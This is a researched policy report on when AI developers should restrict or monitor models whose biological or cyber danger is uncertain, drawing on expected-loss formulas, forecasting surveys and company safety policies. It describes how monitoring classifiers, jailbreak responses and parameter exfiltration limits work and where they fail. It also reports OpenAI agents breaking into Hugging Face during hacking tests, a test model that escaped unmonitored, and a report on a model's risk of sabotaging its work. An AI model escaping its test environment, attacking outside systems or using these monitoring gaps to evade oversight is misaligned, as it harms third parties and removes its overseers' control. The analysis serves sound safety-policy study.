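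Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already had. If the experts' hypothetical answers had held, forecasts for 2028 should have risen to around 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a very similar event, the median was still 0.3%. This suggests that people's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what they will think once the event has happened, although it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups were different.

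*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also estimates the size of the loss. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. Using historical cases and expert judgement, it concludes that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion.

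Dividing the 12,000 expected deaths by the added probability of 0.85% implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A restriction that removed half of the added risk would be worth imposing if it cost less than about $50 billion a year. But that threshold depends on the assumed effect on graduates, and the laboratory trial with 2025 models found no effect that large, even on a simpler set of tasks.

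### What is more evidence worth?

Better evidence is valuable if it might change a decision. In the first example, a developer with p at 1% restricts and expects a total of 6. If it could learn for certain whether the danger was real, it would restrict only in the 1% of cases where it needed to, and its expected total would fall by 0.99 to 5.01. That reduction is nearly as much as the developer loses by restricting. With p at 0.01%, the developer would do nothing without better evidence, and a perfect answer would lower its expected total by only about 0.05.

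Real evidence is never that good. To study how much one real trial changed people's minds, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the 77 forecasters to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

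This was a large surprise, but it had little effect on the forecasters' view of the danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change may have been small partly because the estimate includes outbreaks unrelated to AI, such as those caused by laboratory accidents.

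The institute also asked the forecasters what they would conclude if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast would be 0.3%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A repeat trial could therefore change the decision of an official whose threshold for acting is between those two values. An official who would already act at 0.1%, or who would not act below 5%, has no reason to wait for it.

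### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people should be more reluctant to make an irreversible choice, such as developing a natural area, if they expect to learn more later.

Suppose a dam would be worth 10 if built now and 9 if built next year. The valley, if left alone, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18, and people will find out which within a year. Building now is worth slightly more than never building, which is worth 9 on average. But waiting is worth 13.5 on average, because people can build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves valuable. This holds even for people who don't mind risk, since the gain comes entirely from keeping the choice open.

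Publishing a model's parameters, like building the dam, is hard to reverse, while keeping the model closed for another six months preserves the option to publish. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports delaying an open release if the developer expects to learn something important in those months.

Restrictions can have irreversible effects as well. Patients can die because a restriction slowed research on a treatment. A law can create agencies and businesses that depend on it, which makes it hard to repeal. The economist Robert Pindyck has made a similar point about environmental policy, where irreversible damage is a reason to act early and irreversible spending is a reason to wait.

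Waiting helps only if the developer learns something from it. Some facts about misuse emerge only after people start using a model, so a developer may learn more from a limited release than from keeping the model in the laboratory. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had this advantage, although each step was irreversible.

A short restriction can keep both choices open. Suppose a developer restricts a model for three months, at a quarter of the yearly cost, while it runs a test that costs 0.1 and shows whether the danger is real. With the earlier figures and p at 1%, the expected total is about 5.4, compared with 6 for a full year's restriction and 5.6 for watching if h is 10%. Watching would be better than the short restriction only if h were below about 5%. In practice the test might be inconclusive, and the developer would then have to decide again after three months, with the restriction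 already in place.

### Drug approval and the price of each error

Drug regulators can make two kinds of error. They can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. By convention, trials limit the chance of a Type I error to 2.5% and have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that these numbers came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

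In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best Type I error rate for trials of treatments for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They estimated the harm from each type of error using US data on the burden of each disease, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. The best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. If their estimates of harm are right, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was far too strict about pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about prostate cancer.

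The best error rate depends on how bad each kind of error is, as a simplified example shows. Suppose half of all the drugs tested work, and a trial is just large enough to meet the usual standard. Someone who thought approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one were equally bad would approve drugs more readily than that standard allows, accepting an 8% chance of each error. Someone who thought rejecting a good drug was five times as bad would accept a 20% chance of approving a useless one to cut the chance of rejecting a good one to about 2%. The usual 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug is the best choice in this example only if that error is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a good one.

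Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest working backwards from a regulator's rules to the weights they imply. The same method works for AI restrictions. A developer that restricts a model at an estimated probability of 1% is acting as if the preventable loss were at least 100 times the loss the restriction causes. If its managers would reject that ratio, their threshold is too low.

Regulators may also have their own reasons to err on the side of caution. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market advocacy group, argues that the FDA is too cautious because the victims of a bad drug are identifiable and appear in newspapers, while those who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed. An AI regulator could face the same pressure. A developer may face the opposite, because it notices lost customers at once, while the harm may fall on strangers years later.

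Fixed error rates have persisted in medicine. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the agency's new guidance covers methods that combine trial data with earlier evidence, but that the first approach it lists for designing such trials is to calibrate them to a Type I error rate. AI developers would find it even harder to replace fixed rates by weighing the harm from each kind of error, because they lack anything like the national disease statistics that Isakov and colleagues used.

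### The dispute over waiting for evidence

People who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about how much evidence governments should demand before acting. Bengio and colleagues say that what they call the "evidence dilemma" arises partly because companies hold much of the evidence. Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong in internal tests, but they often don't publish this information. Models also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to write and put into effect.

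This description is accurate, but a similar dilemma arises with most new technologies. It covers both mistakes officials could make, but not how much evidence is enough to act.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies disclose selectively, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth launch, in 1986, after nine successful missions. Nine successes in a row are good evidence only against a failure rate above about 28%. Casper et al. add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay rules they didn't want.

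They respond by separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they must do it. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to introduce requirements such as registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks. In terms of the formula, such rules cost relatively little and reduce h by helping officials notice a real danger sooner.

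Many of their opponents would accept part of this. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". The comparison with tobacco is harder to defend. Cigarette companies were disputing strong evidence that smoking was killing people, whereas the evidence on AI and biological weapons is thin and mixed. Some industries have abused demands for evidence, but that doesn't make the demand wrong in this case. Reporting rules can also become paperwork that reveals little, and companies fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter laws were needed.

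The precautionary principle favours earlier action. Its strong form requires governments to restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version contradicts itself, because restrictions can also cause serious harm. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a risky drug may let patients die. The principle would then forbid the restriction as well as the activity. Sunstein thinks people find it useful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

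Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that few governments use its strong form. The Rio Declaration, which countries adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to this weaker form.

He also proposed a version for catastrophes. If officials can estimate the probabilities, they should compare expected costs and perhaps pay something extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If they can't, they may reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided it doesn't cost too much. This is difficult to apply to AI because the worst outcome may be terrible whether or not a model is restricted. An unrestricted model might help someone start a pandemic, but restricting it might keep it from scientists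 trying to stop a natural one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that governments should rely on such estimates at all. In a passage from *AI Snake Oil* (2024) quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call estimating the probability of a disaster from AI with human-level general abilities meaningless, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues for resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whichever model an attacker uses. They consider restrictions on access brittle because more and more people will be able to build capable models, and restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

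Resilience reduces the need to restrict a model. If better defences halve the loss from an attack, the formula's threshold for restriction rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the defences also work against stolen and open-weight models. But if the threshold is 0.2%, a government that decides not to restrict is acting as if p were lower, even if it refuses to estimate p. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production, also take years to build, and a restriction might provide some of that time. The experts in the 2025 study expected restrictions and DNA screening together to bring the risk back close to its original level.

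### When p and L are barely known

A decision-maker can use the formula even when p and L are very uncertain, because it requires only their average values. But these averages depend heavily on the most extreme possibilities. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10, 1,000 or 100,000. The middle value gives the familiar threshold of 0.2%, while the average, 33,670, lowers it to about 0.006%, almost entirely because of the worst case.

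The loss from restricting a model, C, may be as uncertain as the loss from leaving it unrestricted. If C is equally likely to be 0.01, 1 or 100, the threshold goes back up to 0.2%. Counting the worst case for an unrestricted model but only the typical loss from a restriction biases the decision toward restricting, and a large enough imagined loss could then justify almost any restriction.

Uncertainty about p creates similar problems. The middle half of the 77 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey gave estimates between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. With a threshold of 0.2%, some of them would clearly favor restrictions and others would clearly oppose them. The median hides this disagreement and is the wrong figure for calculating expected losses, which depend on the mean. If three forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about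 0.44%.

Experts have much more evidence about some risks than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that those estimating cyberattack risk can consult decades of breach reports and records of software flaws. Biology has no comparable record, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, adds that groups of experts disagree with one another and that nobody has found a good way to check their estimates against reality. Some researchers hope to use AI models as simulated experts, but the models' estimates would be just as hard to check.

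A developer could instead ignore p and minimise its largest possible regret. In the first example, restricting needlessly wastes 1, while failing to restrict a real danger loses 499 more than necessary, so the developer should restrict. But the same argument would support restricting a model because of any danger anyone could imagine. The developer would need to set some minimum standard of plausibility, and so would still have to judge p.

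It is often more useful to ask what value of p would change the decision. If every credible estimate of p is above that threshold, the developer should restrict even without knowing exactly what p is. If the estimates fall on both sides, as they do for biology in this example, the developer has a stronger reason to look for options that work reasonably well either way, such as a short restriction or closer monitoring.

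A developer also has more influence over h than over p, which depends partly on the intentions of strangers. To lower h, the developer can build a classifier before it needs one, test its models more often, and agree with DNA suppliers on how to pass on a warning. In the earlier table, cutting h from 20% to 10% raises the threshold for restricting at once from 0.9% to 1.8%, which strengthens the case for watching about as much as halving p would.

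## When a danger cannot be ruled out, should a developer restrict or monitor?

Developers rarely publish an estimate of how likely a danger is. Many instead publish a policy for what they will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. These policies tend to be clearer about models that have plainly crossed a threshold than about models that may have. In two well-documented cases where a model may have crossed one, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the model first and kept testing it.

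### What the companies' policies require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Until February 2026, Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold or had stronger protections in place, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model that might have crossed a threshold was not far away from it, so Anthropic had to protect the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

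It is hard to decide how far short of the danger a test should give its warning. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set the margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because, according to its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), its testers could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do with six times the effective compute. The company also lengthened the maximum gap between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

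Google DeepMind builds a margin into its testing in another way. Its framework, which METR quotes, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

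Where a company should set its alert threshold depends on how often it tests. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every four months, which means it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. A company that tests every six months would therefore have to set its alert at about a third of the task length it considers dangerous. If it tested every two months, it could set the alert at about 70% of that length. Progress can come in jumps, so a careful company would set its alert lower than these figures.

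OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High level, and even while developing one that reaches the Critical level. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out a level, it has usually applied that level's safeguards and continued testing.

OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, small increases in danger from one release to the next add up in the comparison. If the company compared each new model with the tools already on the market, every release could add a little danger without any of them counting as a large step.

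However, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

All of these policies leave much to the companies' judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

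Those scores measure only what companies promised, and aviation has had decades longer to develop its rules. The vagueness still matters most when a test result is unclear. If a company says only that it "may consider" a response, outsiders can't predict what it will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy in which it had implied that it would pause development or release if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment partly because of unclear results.

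Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic applied safeguards anyway, and found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. It also doubted that it could build the strongest protections alone. RAND had judged the highest security standard for model parameters, which requires stopping the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible".

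Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep or strengthen its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Most of the tougher measures are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic commits to delaying a very capable model, if necessary, when the company clearly leads its competitors or when all the relevant competitors have strong protections of their own. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

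In the formula for restricting a model, e is the fraction of the loss that a restriction prevents. Anthropic is in effect arguing that e is small when one company acts alone, because an attacker who can't use Claude may use a rival's model. This argument is reasonable for misuse by outsiders but weaker for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had halted its hacking tests before July 2026, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its competitors were doing.

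In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out an argument for the change. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly protections or pause. The company therefore had a reason to withhold the announcement, which would have been easiest when the evidence was mixed.

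Williams and Freund also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Since its second version, the old policy had contained a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. They concluded that openly admitting these limits was better than retaining a promise the company would not keep.

They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have required a sacrifice, which would have made it a believable sign that the company took a danger seriously. A report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release would not have the same effect. The blogger thezvi was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

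Anthropic also removed its threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, although the old policy didn't yet require one. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

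A company may have good reasons to move a threshold as its models approach it, since it learns more about what the threshold means, but it may also want to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can tell these motives apart only if companies record and justify each change. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with explanations, which helps, but it chooses what to explain. Williams and Freund note, for example, that it gave no reason for removing references to cyber operations from the policy. As a result, Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for hacking, the area where AI has most clearly contributed to harm, although the company restricts hacking in practice.

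### Claude Opus 4: protection before proof

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that its next models might need ASL-3 protections. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, while stating that it had not determined whether the model required them. Anthropic cited worrying biology results, and also said that starting early would let it develop and refine the protections before it really needed them.

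Anthropic restricted the model narrowly, aiming its classifiers at people seeking extended help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, not at people asking for a single fact that anyone can look up. Most users would notice nothing, although the company expected to block some harmless questions by mistake. It also put in place more than 100 security measures to prevent theft of the model's parameters.

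When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It appears never to have used this option. In February 2026 it said it had been working to improve the protections since activating them, and in its current policy it promises to maintain or strengthen them.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant benefit, but it was too small to exclude a doubling of novices' chances, so it was weak support for lifting the protections. Anthropic called the evidence from such work ambiguous and noted that more powerful models were available by the time a study was finished. The company then had to protect those newer models too. It is still unknown whether Opus 4 itself needed ASL-3, and there is now little reason to fund research to find out.

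Anthropic's choice was still defensible. It said its classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computation, and it could not have taken back any help the model had already given an attacker. But a safeguard that a company can in theory remove may become permanent if a better model arrives before anyone has settled whether the old one was dangerous.

### GPT-6 Astra: three weeks from suspicion to confirmation

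OpenAI had taken the same approach before. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on its own, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-defended targets, with little or no human guidance.

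OpenAI stressed that its assessment was preliminary, but acted on it at once. It isolated its test environments, limited Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's parameters, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release.

Astra played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and the preliminary finding as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training. Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research projects on Astra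 and cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical, the first to receive that rating. Two days later the company began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. It restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

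The final rating came 25 days after the first announcement. Testing whether a model can break into a system takes days or weeks, while a laboratory trial with novices takes months. OpenAI could therefore use its precautionary period to find an answer, but Anthropic could not do this with Opus 4.

The final rating showed that OpenAI was right to take its early results seriously. A developer that waited for proof would have spent those weeks training and testing a Critical model under weaker controls.

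OpenAI released a model two days after giving it the highest danger rating. The company's framework allows this if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra with the hacking classifiers turned off, and the results show how much depends on such safeguards continuing to work.

### How monitoring works

Developers still need to monitor a model they have restricted, and those that only monitor have to build a system that can detect a danger and respond in time.

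A monitoring system needs a record of what people ask and how the model answers. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies use simple automatic checks to decide which ones need a more thorough check. In a plan Anthropic published in October 2024, one classifier scores each answer while the model is writing it, and others examine the answers in more depth afterwards, when speed matters less. In one version of the plan, a small model scans the text and sends anything suspicious to a more capable one, and human reviewers handle cases that call for judgement.

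Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The small model catches 95 of these and also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 100,000. The larger model reads what the small one flagged. It confirms 90 of the 95 dangerous conversations and wrongly keeps 0.5% of the flagged harmless ones, about 500. Reviewers then read about 590 conversations a day, of which about one in seven is dangerous. The larger model reads only 1% of the traffic, but the system misses ten dangerous conversations.

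Depending on what they find, the reviewers may ban an account or warn a likely victim. If someone has found a new jailbreak, banning that person isn't enough, because others can use it too. Anthropic plans to generate artificial examples that resemble the jailbreak and train a new classifier on them. Until a fix is ready, it can change the instructions it gives the model.

OpenAI has published more about how it monitors models inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets different protections for research, internal use and public release. Models in training have no internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research job, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

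A fast stop helps only if someone notices the problem. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company did not trace it to them until 20 July. Thirty-five seconds is trivial compared with those nine days. In the formula for watching, h (the chance of responding too late) depends on how long people take to detect, understand and stop a hazard.

A company can quickly withdraw access to a public model but may be unable to do so for only some users. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A company that knows more about its users can respond to a danger without cutting off everyone's access.

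Finally, the developer has to retest the model. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. If it determines that a model used inside the company poses much greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These rules are mostly triggered by new models, but an old model also needs retesting when people build better tools for it.

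### Which requests to allow, watch and block

A developer can both restrict and monitor the same model, blocking some requests and allowing others while watching how people use the answers. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 do this for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Type of request | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
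|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High risk, but with legitimate uses | Breaking into a client's system to test its defences, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block for now |
| Low risk, and more useful to defenders | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
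| Benign | Repairing known flaws, analysing malicious software, studying for a qualification | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks some requests despite their legitimate uses because they help attackers far more than they help defenders. Blocking is less important for low-risk requests. The company also monitors use after the fact, so it can let a request through and still investigate it.

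The classifiers can't sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and the company blocks many that are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million requests about security come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 800 of these and 10,000 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it blocks 950 and 50,000. The wider margin stops 150 more requests from attackers but blocks about 267 more harmless requests for each one. That may be justified if one successful attack could shut down a hospital, but may not be if most of the attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

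How a developer should handle a high-risk request depends mostly on who is asking. A security tester hired to break into a company's network and a criminal could send the model the same words. Anthropic therefore expects to block these requests until it can limit them to "known good actors". In 2024, it proposed judging applicants for such verified access on how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is. OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for selected testers.

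Verified access lets a developer keep its strongest restrictions on unverified users while professionals continue to work. But a check on someone's identity and employer doesn't show what they will do with the answers. Some of the suspicious biology cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved trained scientists, one of them at a credible institution. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, perhaps more closely than ordinary users, because the classifiers no longer block their requests.

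Anthropic applies an uplift test to requests to find software flaws. It tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees value in letting it find the rest so that defenders can repair them. A blocked request can therefore become allowed as other models improve.

That makes sense for a single flaw, because a flaw that many models can find is hardly secret. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies across the industry measure risk relative to their competitors, they may all weaken their standards over time. Each would be right that its own model added little danger, while the total danger kept rising. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biology threshold, avoids this problem, but it would eventually require companies to guard information that anyone could get from a free model.

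### Where monitoring fails

A developer can monitor a model only while people have to use it through the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, the developer has no conversations to examine and no accounts to ban, so it has to settle any doubt about a serious danger before release.

Thieves could put a closed model in the same position, so Anthropic paired Opus 4's classifiers with protection for its parameters. One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the parameters. In a hypothetical case where the parameters take up 2 terabytes and no more than 1 megabyte a second can leave unnoticed, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to spot the unusual traffic. Anthropic designed the protections mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. Shortly before it released Opus 4, it amended its policy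 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to stop. It argued that would-be makers of biological weapons were more likely to get unguarded access through a widely usable jailbreak than through theft.

Monitoring after the fact also does little good if a single answer is enough to cause harm. Reviewers have many chances to notice someone who has to ask for help repeatedly over several weeks, but if the model can produce a working attack in one reply, they will find it in the records after the user already has it. In that case h is close to 1, and the developer needs a classifier that blocks the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's decision to block Fable 5 from automatically turning flaws into attacks fits this reasoning.

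Some companies have monitored their own staff and systems less closely than their customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped from OpenAI's test in July was never monitored. OpenAI now requires close monitoring of a model's output for its most capable training runs. This adds about 20% to the computing they need, which could be expensive on a large run. In the earlier worked example, monitoring cost a tenth as much as a restriction. If it costs much more than that, restricting at once looks better.

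Monitoring is harder to evaluate when the danger is rare. A company sees enough hacking to learn which warning signs matter, but it may never knowingly see a real attempt to build a biological weapon. It then can't tell whether nobody has tried or its monitoring has missed the attempts. Having testers send dangerous-looking conversations through the system partly solves this problem. If the system catches 59 out of 59, the company can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of conversations like those. But real attackers may behave differently from the testers, and the company has no real cases to compare them with.

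Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. Most of the people whose conversations a company stores have done nothing wrong, and many have discussed their health, their employer's secrets or unpublished research. Thieves could also steal the stored conversations. Deleting them quickly reduces these risks but makes it harder to detect an attack planned over a long period. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and someone spends four months planning an attack, a reviewer who becomes suspicious on the last day can see only the last month of planning. A company could keep flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest, but it would lose the early ones that looked innocent. By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

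Because of these drawbacks, monitoring is not always gentler than restriction. A narrow classifier that blocks a few kinds of answer may intrude less on most users than a system that allows and records everything.

### When should a developer lift a restriction?

A precautionary safeguard needs a rule for ending it, or it is likely to stay in place. Managers will get the blame if they lift a safeguard and turn out to be wrong, but they may never hear from the people it inconvenienced if they keep it too long.

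Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 was incomplete. It allowed a change if the company found that the model had not passed the threshold, but it did not specify a test that could establish this or a deadline for deciding.

The condition for ending OpenAI's pause in August was more practical than Anthropic's condition, which Anthropic could meet only by learning how dangerous Opus 4 was. OpenAI could resume work once it had improved its own security enough to meet the new standard. Like Anthropic, it set no date. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there". OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

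An expiry date would force a company to decide whether to keep a restriction. A light restriction against a minor danger could end on that date unless someone renewed it. Automatic expiry would be reckless when the danger is a possible catastrophe, because a test might be late or inconclusive. The company could instead set an expiry date for its justification. The restriction would stay in place, but the company would have to publish a new justification or remove it. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions stop being true.

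The company also needs to say what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. The formula for restricting a model suggests several possibilities:

- A better test shows that the danger is much less likely than the company feared, which lowers p.
- Attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, so the restriction prevents little harm and e is small.
- Another defence, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, has reduced the loss an attack would cause or the chance that it succeeds.
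- A narrower safeguard prevents nearly as much harm at a much lower cost.

Only the first of these requires the company to show that it was wrong about the model, so under the others it can relax its safeguards even if the danger is real. A company that relies on attackers having alternatives should have to show that those alternatives exist and work about as well as its model, since it will often be tempted to assume this.

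The retest should use current tools and prompts, and the company should decide beforehand which result would count. This can be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a new trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group, four or five times as many as the original had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial that measured progress through smaller steps could use fewer people but would provide less evidence about whether they could finish.

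For Opus 4, a complete rule might have required Anthropic to keep the classifiers for a year while it ran such a trial. If the trial ruled out a doubling of novices' chances, the company would narrow the classifiers and have experts check a random sample of the newly allowed answers every week. If it didn't, the company would keep the classifiers as they were for another six months and publish its reasons. If a more capable model replaced Opus 4 before then, the deadline would apply to the new model, so that Anthropic would still have to settle the question.

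Developers can also lift a restriction in stages, starting with verified professionals, which limits the damage if lifting it was a mistake. But a few months without incident among vetted users are only weak evidence about what the public would do, so each wider release needs its own monitoring period and stated criteria for reversing it.

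## What does unnecessary restriction cost?

How long a developer should keep a precautionary safeguard depends partly on how much it gets in people's way. Developers rarely measure this cost, which is the C in the formula for restricting a model. Claude Fable 5 is the most useful case to study because Anthropic released it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and later explained why.

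### Fable 5 and biology

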